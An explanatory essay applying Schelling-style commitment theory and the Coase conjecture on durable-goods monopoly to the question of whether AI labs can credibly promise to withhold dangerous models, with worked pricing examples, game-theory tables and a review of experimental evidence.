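# Can AI developers bind themselves? Durable-goods commitment problems and the credibility of lab self-restraint

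## What it takes for an AI company's promise to hold back to be believed

A small number of companies, usually called AI labs, develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, which are programs that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make these models valuable also seem to make them dangerous in the wrong hands. Labs therefore sometimes hold back something they could sell, and sometimes promise to keep holding it back. Such a promise is easy to make but may become very hard to keep once a release could bring in revenue or a competitor has released something similar. Customers, governments and other labs have to judge in advance whether the lab will keep its promise then.

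### Three forms of self-restraint

Self-restraint is a lab's choice to withhold a capability, limit who may use it, or price it above the level that would maximise the lab's future profit.

OpenAI took the first course in September 2026. Beaumont (2026) reported that the company was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Labs can withhold knowledge as well as models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that neither company was publishing its methods.

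Anthropic is also the example of the second form. It kept its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking ability and offered it to selected users through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Clear cases of the third form, high pricing, are hard to find. A lab could in principle charge so much for a model that finds software flaws that only large banks and governments would buy it. But Anthropic charged the same price for the two models it launched in November 2026, Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity work and Fable 5.2 for general use. Both cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of text that labs count to measure use), down from $10 and $50 for the previous versions, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Price is therefore not what keeps would-be attackers from using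 Mythos. High pricing still matters for the theory, because economists worked out much of what they know about broken promises by studying prices.

### Which releases a lab can undo

How far a lab can reverse a release depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download. The boundary that matters most for a lab's promises is whether outsiders can get the weights.

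With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests through an app or their own software, paying by use or by subscription. A restricted release is hosted access for selected users only. In both cases, as Zhang points out, the developer can update the safety filters, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley 2026) stresses, in discussing misuse by terrorists, that the developer can also see who is using the model and for what. These controls can't undo harm already done. If a customer has used the model to find a software flaw, the lab can't take back that knowledge, but it can stop the model from being used to find another.

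On the other side lie open weights, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a real barrier to casual misusers. Motivated people will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The developer cannot force a repair on those copies either. Publication of the weights is therefore the one form of release that a lab cannot reverse. (Theft would have the same effect without the lab's consent, though the report knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.)

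### Commitments and stated intentions

The modern study of binding promises owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling and his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Three decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling quoted the book's central idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". A negotiator who cannot make a concession may do better than one who can, provided the other side knows about the constraint.

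In this tradition, a commitment is an arrangement that removes a later option or penalizes taking it, and a stated intention does neither. When OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September 2026, it said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company may well have meant it, but it alone would decide when it was confident, and the announcement mentioned no contract it would break or deposit it would lose by resuming early.

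A promise is credible if its maker will still want to keep it, or will have to keep it, when the time comes. So a promise can be credible without any commitment behind it. For example, a lab that promises not to release a model nobody would buy will keep its word. When a lab will be tempted to break its promise, it needs a commitment device, which can be anything that makes the promise credible, such as a contract, a deposit, a lock, a law, or a reputation the lab would hate to lose.

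Most of what labs have published falls short of this. Many have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of these frameworks on criteria that included whether the company had a clear policy of halting development if its safeguards proved insufficient. On that criterion, the highest score was 50 per cent, which four companies received for wording such as Anthropic's pledge to pause training. The other eight got 25 per cent or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which leaves it free not to. The grades are for wording, so a company could get full marks and still be free to rewrite its policy the following year.

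A stronger commitment device would be both observable and irreversible. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014), a set of lecture notes on deterrence, gives these as the two conditions for limiting one's own choices convincingly. The standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Similarly, Hernán Cortés beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat.

Publishing a model's weights meets both of Slantchev's conditions, since everyone can see it and nobody can take it back, but it binds the lab to openness. No equally simple act binds a lab to restraint, because a lab that holds a model back today can still release it later. Deleting the weights comes closest, but the lab would keep its staff, data and know-how, and could train a similar model again. That might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, going by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s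 figure for leading models, so deletion would make a later release expensive without ruling it out. Outsiders would also have trouble confirming that no copy survived.

Limits that a lab can stretch gradually pose a further difficulty. Slantchev describes "salami tactics", by which an opponent gets around a threat in steps too small to trigger it. A lab could do the same to its own promise. If it has promised to serve only selected users, it can approve another fifty customers each month until nearly everyone who wants the model has it, without ever plainly breaking its word.

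### A two-step game

Game theorists analyse promises by writing down who chooses when, and what each outcome is worth to each party. In this example, a lab has built a dangerous model and promises not to release it. A government can either rely on that promise or pass a law that forbids the release but also burdens the lab's other products. If the government relies on the promise, the lab then chooses whether to keep its word or release the model. The numbers below are invented, and the main result depends only on their order.

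| Government's choice | Lab's later choice | Value to the lab | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the law | None: the law forbids release | 3 | 5 |
| Relies on the promise | Keeps its word | 6 | 8 |
| Relies on the promise | Releases the model | 10 | 0 |

Both sides prefer the second row to the first, but they will not reach it. A careful official first works out what the lab will do once the government has decided against a law. By then the lab has already gained whatever it could from being trusted, so it will release and get 10 rather than hold back and get 6. The official therefore expects 0 without a law and 5 with one, and passes the law, which leaves the lab with 3.

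This is backward induction, game theorists' term for reasoning from the end of a game to its beginning. The government considers the last choice first because the value of its own choice depends on it. The promise isn't in the table because words alone don't change the numbers. When the lab makes the promise, it may sincerely intend to settle for 6.

Myerson (2009) similarly argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if a promise is useful to its maker only because it influences somebody else, there is no general reason to expect the maker to want to keep it once the other has acted. Slantchev adds that a threat burdens its maker if it fails, whereas a promise does so precisely when it succeeds. The lab in the example is tempted to break its promise only because the government believed it.

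Suppose the lab can sign up to a penalty for releasing the model. Any penalty above 4 brings the value of release below 6, so the lab will keep its word. The government can see this, and both reach the outcome in the second row. The lab never triggers the penalty, so it pays nothing and is better off by 3 than without the penalty. This illustrates Schelling's idea that a party can gain by making one of its own options worse.

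The government may be only partly confident that a particular lab would keep its promise regardless of the money. Relying on the promise is then worth 8 times the probability that the lab would keep it, so it beats the law's 5 when that probability is above five in eight. The government might therefore rely on a promise from a lab with a good record but not on the same promise from another lab.

Records matter for another reason, which Myerson illustrates with two players who meet twice. In the first meeting each can be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 30, and if both are aggressive, each gets 20. An aggressive player who meets a friendly one gets 50 and leaves the other nothing. If the second meeting has the same payoffs, a promise to reward friendliness with friendliness cannot be believed, because aggression gives a higher payoff in the last round whatever the other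 player does. Myerson then changes the second meeting so that the best reply depends on what each player expects. If both expect friendliness, they are friendly and get 50 each, and if both expect aggression, they are aggressive and get 20 each. A player who gains an extra 20 through aggression in the first meeting can now lose 30 in the second, because both players may then expect aggression. Friendliness in the first meeting holds as long as the players' discount factor (δ), the value they place now on a unit in the next round, is more than two thirds.

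Myerson was writing about states and institutions, so applying his argument to AI labs is an inference. It suggests that reputation restrains a lab only if the lab has valuable future dealings to protect, its partners would really withdraw their trust, and it is not so short of money that it gives little weight to the future. Myerson is wary of treating contracts as a complete answer, even though they look more reliable, because we would still have to explain what commits officials to enforce them.

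### The later self and the rival

The lab in the table has no competitors. Its trouble comes entirely from the choice it will face later, with the same model, after others have acted. Two bodies of economics deal with this problem. One grew out of the Coase conjecture, which holds that even a monopolist will end up undercutting its own prices if its product lasts for years and it cannot commit to future prices. The other concerns time inconsistency, where the plan that is best for an actor today is no longer best for it when the time comes, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

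Pressure from rivals is different, and a second example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a lab gets 6 from keeping a model back and 5 from releasing it. The lab will prefer restraint as long as it has no competitor. Then a competitor releases a comparable model and draws customers away. Holding back is now worth 2 and releasing is worth 4, so the lab releases. Its preferences have not changed. It would still prefer that neither company had released, but the competitor's release has ruled that out.

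People inside the labs mostly describe their situation in this second way. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote that no lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That is too strong if taken literally, since by late September OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a lab can evidently stop by itself for a while. The petition is more persuasive as a claim that no lab can hold back alone for long.

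The two labs need different remedies. A large enough penalty for breaking its promise solves the first lab's problem. If the same penalty applied only to the second lab, that lab would keep its promise, but its customers would move to the competitor and the dangerous capability would reach the public anyway. The second lab needs a way to constrain its competitor's choice as well as its own. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which pressure led to a release, because a lab that releases a model for the revenue has an incentive to blame the competition.

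### Promises that bind too well

A credible promise can still be a bad one. Slantchev's extreme case is a machine that retaliates automatically and nobody can stop. Its threat is perfectly credible, but a single false alarm sets off the disaster it was meant to prevent. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air that would head for their targets in a crisis. It then required them to wait at agreed points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made retaliation less automatic but left room for human judgment.

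A lab that binds itself runs a milder version of the same risk, because it makes the promise when it knows least about the model. Later tests may show that the danger was small, or that hospitals and software companies need the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. In those cases it would help to have an escape clause, which lets the lab suspend its promise under stated conditions. But the clause also restores some of the temptation that the commitment removed, and how much depends on who decides whether the conditions are met.

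Restraint can also benefit the company. A company that could credibly promise never to widen access or cut its price could charge its first customers more, because they would gain nothing by waiting. It could truthfully call this promise self-restraint, but the promise would let it keep charging a monopoly price even if it protected no one from a dangerous model.

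## Why the seller of a durable good undercuts its own price

Customers will pay a company's high opening price only if they expect that price to last. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, explained why they have reason to doubt that it will, even when the company has no competitors. His argument concerns durable goods, which remain useful for many periods, so customers can delay buying and do not return once they are satisfied.

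### The landowner and the buyers who wait

The economist Ronald Coase imagined one person who owns all the land in the United States. If many owners competed instead, as VoxEU retells the example, the price would settle at the level where all the land sells. We would expect a single owner to sell less than that, at a higher price per acre.

After the first sales, the owner has the buyers' money and still holds the unsold land. Selling some of it slightly cheaper brings in more money and costs the owner nothing, because the fall in land values hurts only the people who have already paid. The owner has the same reason to cut the price again after each round of sales, until it reaches the competitive level. Buyers can work this out in advance, so hardly anyone pays the high price. Coase concluded that the owner's monopoly power would vanish "in the twinkling of an eye".

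The Coase conjecture is that a monopolist selling a durable good loses its monopoly profit as price changes become frequent. The owner's plan to hold land back is time-inconsistent. The owner could keep the high price by signing a binding contract never to sell the rest, or by renting the land out, since renting out more land would lower the rent on all of it.

### Two chances to sell

A small example shows how much the seller loses. Suppose production costs nothing, each buyer wants one unit, and buyers' values (the most each would pay) are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the total number of buyers is set to 1, a price of 0.5 attracts half of them. A seller with a single chance to sell earns the most at that price, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

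Now suppose the seller has two periods and everyone's discount factor δ is 0.5, so a gain next period counts half as much as the same gain today. A seller who could commit would announce a price of 0.5 for both periods. Nobody would gain by waiting, and the profit would again be 0.25. Nancy Stokey proved in 1979 that a committed seller cannot do better, as Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) recount in their survey, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*.

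Without commitment, the calculation has to start from the second period. If everyone with a value above v has already bought, the remaining values run from 0 to v, so the seller's best price is v/2. Half of the remaining buyers accept that price, which earns the seller v²/4.

In the first period, a buyer whose value is exactly v must find it equally good to buy now at price p₁ or to wait and pay v/2:

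v − p₁ = δ(v − v/2), which gives p₁ = (1 − δ/2)v = 0.75v

The seller therefore chooses v to maximise the revenue from the first period plus the discounted revenue from the second:

0.75v(1 − v) + 0.5 × v²/4 = 0.75v − 0.625v²

Profit is highest at v = 0.6 when the discount factor δ is 0.5, and at v = (2 − δ)/(4 − 3δ) in general. With δ = 0.5, the seller opens at 0.45 and sells to the top 40 per cent of buyers, then cuts the price to 0.30 and sells to another 30 per cent. Profit is 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.225, a tenth less than with commitment.

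Opening at 0.5 would not help, because buyers would expect a cut and only those with values above two thirds would buy at once. The price would then fall to one third, for a total profit of 0.222. The seller opens at 0.45 because that is the most profitable opening price given that it will want to cut the price later.

The size of the loss depends on how patient the seller and buyers are. Güth, Kröger and Normann (2002), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Privately Known Impatience*, solve the two-period case for sellers and buyers with different discount factors. If buyers hardly mind waiting and the seller cares almost only about money today, both prices approach 0.25 and profit falls to 0.125. If the seller is patient and the buyers are not, it can charge two thirds and then one third, and earn 0.333, which is more than an ordinary monopolist earns. This is possible because impatient buyers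 pay the high price even though they know a lower one is coming.

### Many chances to sell

Two periods are too few to show the collapse that Coase described. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) extends the same backward calculation to as many as 200 periods. The table gives the seller's profit without commitment, compared with 0.25 when the seller can commit. The last row comes from the formula for a market that never closes.

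| Selling periods | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.207 | 0.154 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 0.207 | 0.120 | 0.158 |
| 200 | 0.207 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| No last period | 0.207 | 0.120 | 0.045 |

Buyers' patience alone does little to reduce the seller's profit. With two periods and a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the seller keeps 99 per cent of the monopoly profit because buyers know it cannot cut the price again after the second period. The closing date works as a commitment device. Profit collapses only when buyers are patient and the seller has many opportunities to cut the price.

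When selling can go on forever, every period looks like the one before on a smaller scale. Let v now stand for the highest value among the buyers who remain. The seller charges a price p = μv, sells to everyone down to some value w, and earns βv² from that point on, where μ and β are constants to be found. A buyer at w must be indifferent between paying p now and paying μw in the next period:

w − p = δ(w − μw)

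Given this condition, the seller picks w to maximise p(v − w) + δβw². With s = √(1 − δ), the solution is

μ = s/(1 + s) and β = μ/2

Because v starts at 1, μ is the opening price and β the total profit. For δ = 0.99, s is 0.1, so the seller opens at about 0.091 and earns about 0.045. In each period it sells to the top eleventh of the remaining buyers and lowers the price by an eleventh, to 0.083, 0.075 and so on. A buyer willing to pay 0.91 gets the good for 0.09. In Rawat's 200-period market, the seller opens a little higher, at 0.115, and earns 0.058. Money in the 200th period is still worth 13 per cent of money today, so the closing date still protects the seller slightly.

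Ausubel and colleagues use the formula to calculate opening prices at a real interest rate of 10 per cent a year. A seller who can change the price every week opens at 4.2 per cent of the highest buyer's value, and one who can change it every day opens at 1.63 per cent. By the same formula, a seller who could change it only once a year would open at about 24 per cent. Because the formula contains a square root, the opening price falls gradually, halving only when price changes become about four times as frequent. Even so, the weekly seller earns only about a twelfth of the monopoly profit.

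### What economists proved

Coase argued in words, and the proofs took more than a decade. In 1981, Stokey solved the case of evenly spread values and confirmed the conjecture for that solution. Jeremy Bulow showed in 1982 that a durable-goods monopolist would rather rent than sell. A monopolist who rents the same good to the same customers avoids the loss, which shows that the loss comes from the seller's freedom to sell more later.

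Stokey assumed that buyers forecast prices correctly but did not model their individual decisions. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson modeled those decisions in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (1985; journal version 1986). They treated the market as a game in which the seller's and every buyer's plan must be the best available after any sequence of past prices, even one the seller was never expected to choose. Their results depend on whether even the least interested buyer values the good at more than it costs to produce.

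In one example, production costs nothing, half the buyers value the good at 3 and the other half at 1, and both buyers and seller value a gain next period at half as much as the same gain today (a discount factor, δ, of 0.5). The seller charges 2 in the first period and 1 in the second. A buyer who values the good at 3 gains 1 by paying 2 today. Waiting to pay 1 would bring a gain of 2, which is also worth 1 today. If each group counts as one unit, the seller earns 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. It could earn 3 by committing to a price of 3 forever, or 2 by charging 1 at once. As buyers and seller become more patient and δ approaches 1, the opening price falls towards 1 and profit towards 2.

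The price in this example stops at the lowest buyer's value, well above the production cost of zero. Everyone accepts that price, so the seller never has a reason to go below it. (Rawat writes that the price in this case falls to marginal cost, which is not what Gul and colleagues proved.) The market also ends at that price. Once fewer than half of the high-value buyers remain, the seller earns more by charging 1 and selling to everybody than by holding out for 2. Buyers and seller can reason back from that final sale, and apart from rare coincidences in the numbers there is only one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently. The Coase conjecture can therefore be proved here without further conditions, and the opening price falls to the lowest buyer's value as the periods get shorter.

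Reasoning back from a final sale doesn't work if some buyers value the good at barely more than its cost, as in the example with values from 0 to 1. Somebody is then always left who would pay a little more than cost, so the market never closes. Gul and colleagues found infinitely many equilibria in this case, even with evenly spread values. They could still prove the conjecture, but only for equilibria in which each buyer's decision depends on the current price and not on the seller's earlier behavior, which real buyers do remember.

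### How a reputation can hold the price up

In *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) let buyers take past prices into account and found that the earlier result no longer had to hold. They proved that, as the time between price changes shrinks towards zero, the seller's profit can be anything from zero to the full monopoly profit.

In this model, the seller opens near the monopoly price and then lowers it very slowly. As long as it keeps to this path, buyers expect it to continue. If it ever cuts faster, they conclude that it has given up on high prices, expect the low prices of the Coase conjecture from then on, and refuse to pay more. The seller therefore keeps to the slow path, because a single faster cut would destroy the value of all its later sales.

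An example shows why this can work. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, and the seller opens at a price of 0.5 and lowers it by 1 per cent a year. Waiting saves so little that everyone who values the good at more than 0.55 buys at once, which brings in 0.225. The other buyers buy gradually over the following decades and add about 0.023 in present value. The total is 0.248, almost as much as the seller would earn with full commitment.

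After the opening sale, the seller is tempted to sell quickly to everyone who is left. But if it can change the price every week, buyers who have lost faith in it will wait for a very low price, and selling to them brings in only about 0.006. Keeping to the slow path is worth 0.023, so the seller keeps to it. If it could change the price only once a year, those buyers would accept a higher price, and the seller would leave the slow path because that would bring in about 0.035, compared with 0.024 for staying on it. Frequent price changes ruin the monopolist in Coase's argument, but in Ausubel and Deneckere's they make the punishment for a hasty cut severe enough to deter it.

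The price has to keep falling, however slowly. At a constant price of 0.5, everyone willing to pay it would buy on the first day. The seller would then expect no further income, so it would lose nothing by breaking its promise.

The reputation can also last only if the market has no foreseeable end. If even the least interested buyer values the good at clearly more than its cost, there will be a last sale. The threat has no force at that sale, so it has none at the sale before it, and so on back to the first, just as the promise of friendliness failed in Myerson's game of two meetings.

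Economists disagree about how seriously to take these reputational equilibria. Gul and colleagues favoured an equilibrium in which reputation plays no role, partly because a small change in demand should change behaviour only a little. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere reply that a rule against responding to past behaviour would also exclude cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player could gain by cheating today but cooperates for fear of retaliation tomorrow. This is a convincing reason to study reputation. But the theorem does not establish which equilibrium a seller is in, and the price will collapse if buyers expect it to.

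The argument also applies beyond land and machines. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li 2025) studies a data broker that negotiates repeatedly with a manufacturer. If the broker can offer only one dataset at one price at a time, and both sides are patient enough, its profit can again lie anywhere between what it would earn by selling immediately at a low price and what it would earn with full commitment. If it can offer a menu of datasets and prices, it earns the full-commitment profit immediately.

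The result suggests, by inference, that reputation can support an AI lab's gradual widening of access better than a permanent refusal. A lab that adds customers gradually may keep to its announced pace because one sudden expansion would lead everyone else to wait for a general release. Once it has sold to everyone it promised to serve, it no longer risks losing sales of that model by expanding access, so it would need another reason to keep the rest of the public out, such as a law or the trust of customers for its next model.

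### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested these predictions by paying volunteers to act as sellers and buyers. The experimenter gives each buyer a private value, and the buyer earns that value minus the price. A discount factor shrinks the earnings from later periods.

Early experiments went against the theory. In *On Durable Goods Monopolies* (1995), Werner Güth, Peter Ockenfels and Klaus Ritzberger matched each seller with ten buyers whose values were evenly spread, for two or three periods. Prices were typically above the single-period monopoly price, which is the best price for a seller with only one chance to sell, and they did not respond to the discount factors as predicted. In *Durable-goods monopoly* (2000), Reynolds compared markets of one, two and six periods, with one or five buyers. Average prices stayed below the single-period monopoly price, but sellers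 with several periods set higher opening prices than sellers with one, while the theory predicted lower ones.

Buyers in Reynolds's experiments also departed from the predictions. They often turned down prices at which they would have profited, and prices then tended to fall. Coase expected buyers to refuse high prices in the hope of better ones, but these buyers did so more often than the theory predicts, and sellers did not lower their opening prices enough in response.

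Cason and Sharma (2001) found more mixed results with one seller and two buyers. In one version, the seller knew that one buyer had a high value and the other a low one, so it should have held out for a high price, because the low-value buyer would not get a lower offer until the other had bought. In the other version, there was a small chance that both buyers had the same value, which should have led to lower prices. Opening prices in both versions were closer to those predicted for the second. A higher chance of another round reduced opening prices only in the version where it should have made no difference.

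These are weak tests of a price collapse that needs many periods. In the worked example with two periods, the predicted opening price is 0.45 instead of 0.50, a gap that ordinary mistakes could easily hide. Mistakes do not so easily explain why opening prices rose with the number of periods. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, suggest that concerns about fairness hindered the collapse. Some sellers dislike selling to a high-value buyer at a very low price, and sellers who care only about money can profit by acting as if they dislike it too.

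Fanning and Kloosterman therefore designed a test in which the hidden information was a player's concern for fairness. One player proposed how to divide 100 chips, and the other accepted or refused. After a refusal, the chips lost 5 per cent of their value and the proposer tried again, with no limit on the number of rounds. The proposer did not know whether the other player would refuse anything less than equal earnings. Each refusal made that seem more likely and gave the proposer a reason to offer more, so players who cared only about money could also gain by refusing. If Coase's reasoning holds, proposers should offer something close to equal earnings from the start.

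In a bargaining experiment with 236 students at the University of Virginia, more than 92 per cent of the final divisions were within 10 per cent of an equal one. Fair-minded people might have chosen that anyway, so a comparison with a game in which the proposer made a single final offer is more informative. When each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer, responders earned 52 per cent more in the repeated game than in the single-offer game, and proposers earned 28 per cent less. The published version, *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (2022), also reports a close match with the theory. The experiment supports Coase's reasoning about repeated offers, although nobody in it was selling a durable good to a market.

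Practice seems to help in ordinary selling experiments. Güth, Kröger and Normann had 72 participants in Berlin play a two-period market 40 times. Each player had a discount factor of 0.3 or 0.7 and knew only their own. Buyers paid more than the good was worth to them in only six of 1,037 purchases. As predicted, patient buyers turned down profitable opening offers more often than impatient buyers did, and patient sellers asked for higher prices.

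Buehler, Epper and colleagues (2024) tested the value of commitment by letting some sellers fix their future prices and leaving others free to change them. The theory predicted average prices well, but the power to commit made little difference to how sellers set prices. Many sellers who could have fixed one high price instead committed to prices that varied over time, and they left buyers a substantial share of the gains from trade.

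## Which exceptions to the Coase conjecture apply to AI models

Some sellers of durable goods keep their prices well above cost. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) reports that the economists Alex Tabarrok and Tim Groseclose tested the Coase conjecture on e-books. E-books should fit the conjecture because a reader needs only one copy and can hardly resell it, another copy costs very little to supply, and the publisher can change the price quickly. Tabarrok and Groseclose used the prices of public-domain e-books to estimate the cost of supplying another copy. The prices of other e-books started well above that cost and sometimes rose, and the books kept selling for many periods.

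Tabarrok and Groseclose ruled out rising production costs and a small number of buyers as explanations for why the conjecture fails for books. Tabarrok thinks publishers can commit to a price. Groseclose thinks readers who don't buy a book today move on to something else and never come back to it. Economists have found several other conditions under which the conjecture fails. They were not writing about AI labs, so this section's applications of their models to AI are inferences.

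### What lasts in an AI model

Coase's argument applies to goods that a customer buys once and keeps. A lab that offers hosted access is in effect renting out its model, because a company that uses the model to check its software pays for today's requests and has to pay again for tomorrow's.

Model weights are durable, so a customer with a copy could run the model for years without paying the lab again. The customer could also pass on a copy and keep the original, which is impossible with land, so the lab might soon be competing with its own customers. A lab that publishes its weights goes straight to a price of zero, so there is no series of price cuts to explain.

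Developers earn money from hosted access as they would from a rental, but some of its effects are as permanent as those of a sale. Once a hosted model has found a flaw in a bank's software, nobody who knows about the flaw, whether the bank or a thief, needs to pay to find it again. Customers can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, and those models keep some of the original's skill.

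### Renting instead of selling

The earlier example, with buyers' values spread evenly from 0 to 1, shows why the monopolist in Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) would rather rent than sell. A monopolist that has sold to the top half of buyers at 0.5 can cut the price to 0.25, sell to another quarter of the market and gain 0.0625. Now suppose the values are for one period's use and the monopolist rents instead. Cutting the rent from 0.5 to 0.25 brings in the same 0.0625 from new renters but loses 0.125 from existing renters, who make up half the market and each pay 0.25 less. The same renters return every period, so the monopolist faces the same calculation each time and they have no reason to expect a cut.

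This exception fits hosted access best. When a lab lowers its list price, as Anthropic did when it launched Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, customers who would have kept paying the old price also pay less. If labs cut prices anyway, cheaper computing or competition is a more likely reason than the temptation Coase described.

Renting has a drawback when other companies make complementary products. *Selling and Leasing Strategies for Durable Goods with Complementary Products* shows that a manufacturer who leases has an incentive to limit supply and raise its price once such products appear. The companies that make them foresee this and produce less. Selling commits the manufacturer not to exploit them this way, while leasing commits it not to oversupply its own market, and it can balance these aims by doing some of both. A software company that builds on a hosted model faces a similar risk, because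 the lab could raise the price or withdraw access after the company has come to depend on it. Publishing the weights would remove that risk, so a lab that wants others to build on its model has a commercial reason to publish them.

Some customers may also want a copy that nobody can switch off. *Screening by mode of trade* (Beccuti and Möller, 2021) studies a supplier who trades with a customer over two periods and knows that something may prevent trade in the second. Its example is the American trade embargo of 2019, which stopped Google from continuing to license its apps to the phone maker Huawei. If the supplier is more patient than its customers and the risk of interruption is moderate, it can earn the most by selling to customers who value the product highly and renting to the others. For an AI lab, this would mean that the customers who depend most on the model offer the most money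 for its weights, which the lab could never take back.

### Landlords who know their tenants

A landlord who learns how much each tenant would pay can lose the advantage of renting. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) analyses a seller who deals repeatedly with the same buyer and gradually learns the buyer's valuation.

Suppose half of a landlord's customers value each period's use at 3 and the other half at 1. The good costs nothing to supply, the relationship lasts three periods, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A landlord that cannot tell its customers apart charges 3 each period. It earns 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 = 8.13 from each pair of customers, one of each kind.

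If the landlord can recognise its customers, it can set a separate rent for each. A customer who pays more than 1 in the first period reveals a value of 3 and is charged 3 from then on, while one who refuses appears to have a value of 1 and is charged 1. A high-value customer who refuses therefore gains 2 in each of the two later periods, which is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.42 today. The first period's use is worth only 3, so this customer would turn down even free use if accepting it revealed the higher value.

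The landlord's best plan is to charge everyone 1 in the first period, which teaches it nothing about its customers. In the second period it charges 1.2, which only high-value customers pay. In the third it charges those customers 3 and the others 1. It earns 2 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 4 = 6.32. A seller of the same good would charge 4.71 in the first period and 1.90 in the second, and earn 6.42, so the landlord earns less than the seller because it can identify its customers.

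Liang's lecture notes *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* give the same ranking for Hart and Tirole's model. Renting to anonymous customers earns as much as full commitment, selling earns less, and renting to known customers earns the least. A long-term rental contract that the parties can renegotiate raises the landlord's profit only to what it would earn by selling.

A lab with a public price list mostly resembles the anonymous landlord. Heavy use may reveal how much a customer depends on the model, but that customer still pays the listed price. A restricted release can come closer to Hart and Tirole's case, because the lab has to identify its customers and may negotiate with each one. If a bank reports how many millions the model has saved it, the lab may charge more at renewal, so the bank has a reason to keep quiet. The effect is probably weaker than in the example, because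 the bank may be able to switch to another lab's model, and the lab can charge all approved customers one published price, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5.2.

The landlord who knows its tenants also serves all of them from the start, while the one who can't identify them serves only half. If this carries over to AI, a lab that checks identities for safety reasons may find it harder to restrain itself by keeping prices high.

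### Scarce computing power

In *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, McAfee and Wiseman (2008) object that Coase's landowner could not sell a continent in an afternoon without first hiring and training many sales agents. In their model, the seller must buy capacity before it can serve customers, and it can buy more at any time. Serving everybody at once would take an enormous capacity that would then stand idle. When only a few customers remain, the seller will not pay for more capacity just to reach them sooner. Buyers know this and expect the price to fall slowly, so those who value the good most buy early at a high price.

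McAfee and Wiseman prove that such a seller earns as much as one that fixed its capacity permanently at the start, which is at least 29.8 per cent of the ordinary monopoly profit. The result holds for any capacity cost above zero, however small. It covers the case in which even the least interested buyer values the good slightly above its production cost. They credit the original idea to Bulow.

The share is higher in the example with values from 0 to 1. Let the seller serve customers at a constant rate and reach the last one after T years, with an interest rate of r. At each moment, the price makes the next buyer indifferent between buying now and buying an instant later. With a = rT, the seller's profit is

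[(a − 2) + (a + 2)e⁻ᵃ]/a²

The seller's profit is highest when a is about 2.7, at 0.139, or 56 per cent of the monopoly profit of 0.25. At 10 per cent interest, the seller opens at a price of about 0.65 and takes 27 years to reach the last buyer. No AI model will stay on sale that long, but the mechanism could work over shorter periods if customers are more impatient.

A hosted model needs computing power for every request, so a lab that is short of chips cannot serve the whole market at once. This makes a promise to widen access slowly more believable. But a lab can often move chips from one model to another, whereas the seller in McAfee and Wiseman's model has to buy new capacity. That seller also eventually serves everyone. Scarce computing power can therefore delay a wide release, but it gives the lab no reason to refuse one permanently. A lab's chip shortage does not limit the use of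 open weights, since the users supply the computers.

### Customers who can go elsewhere

Groseclose's explanation of e-book prices comes from *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* (Board and Pycia, 2014). In its model, a buyer can give up in any period and take something else of value, such as another seller's product. The seller then charges the monopoly price in every period.

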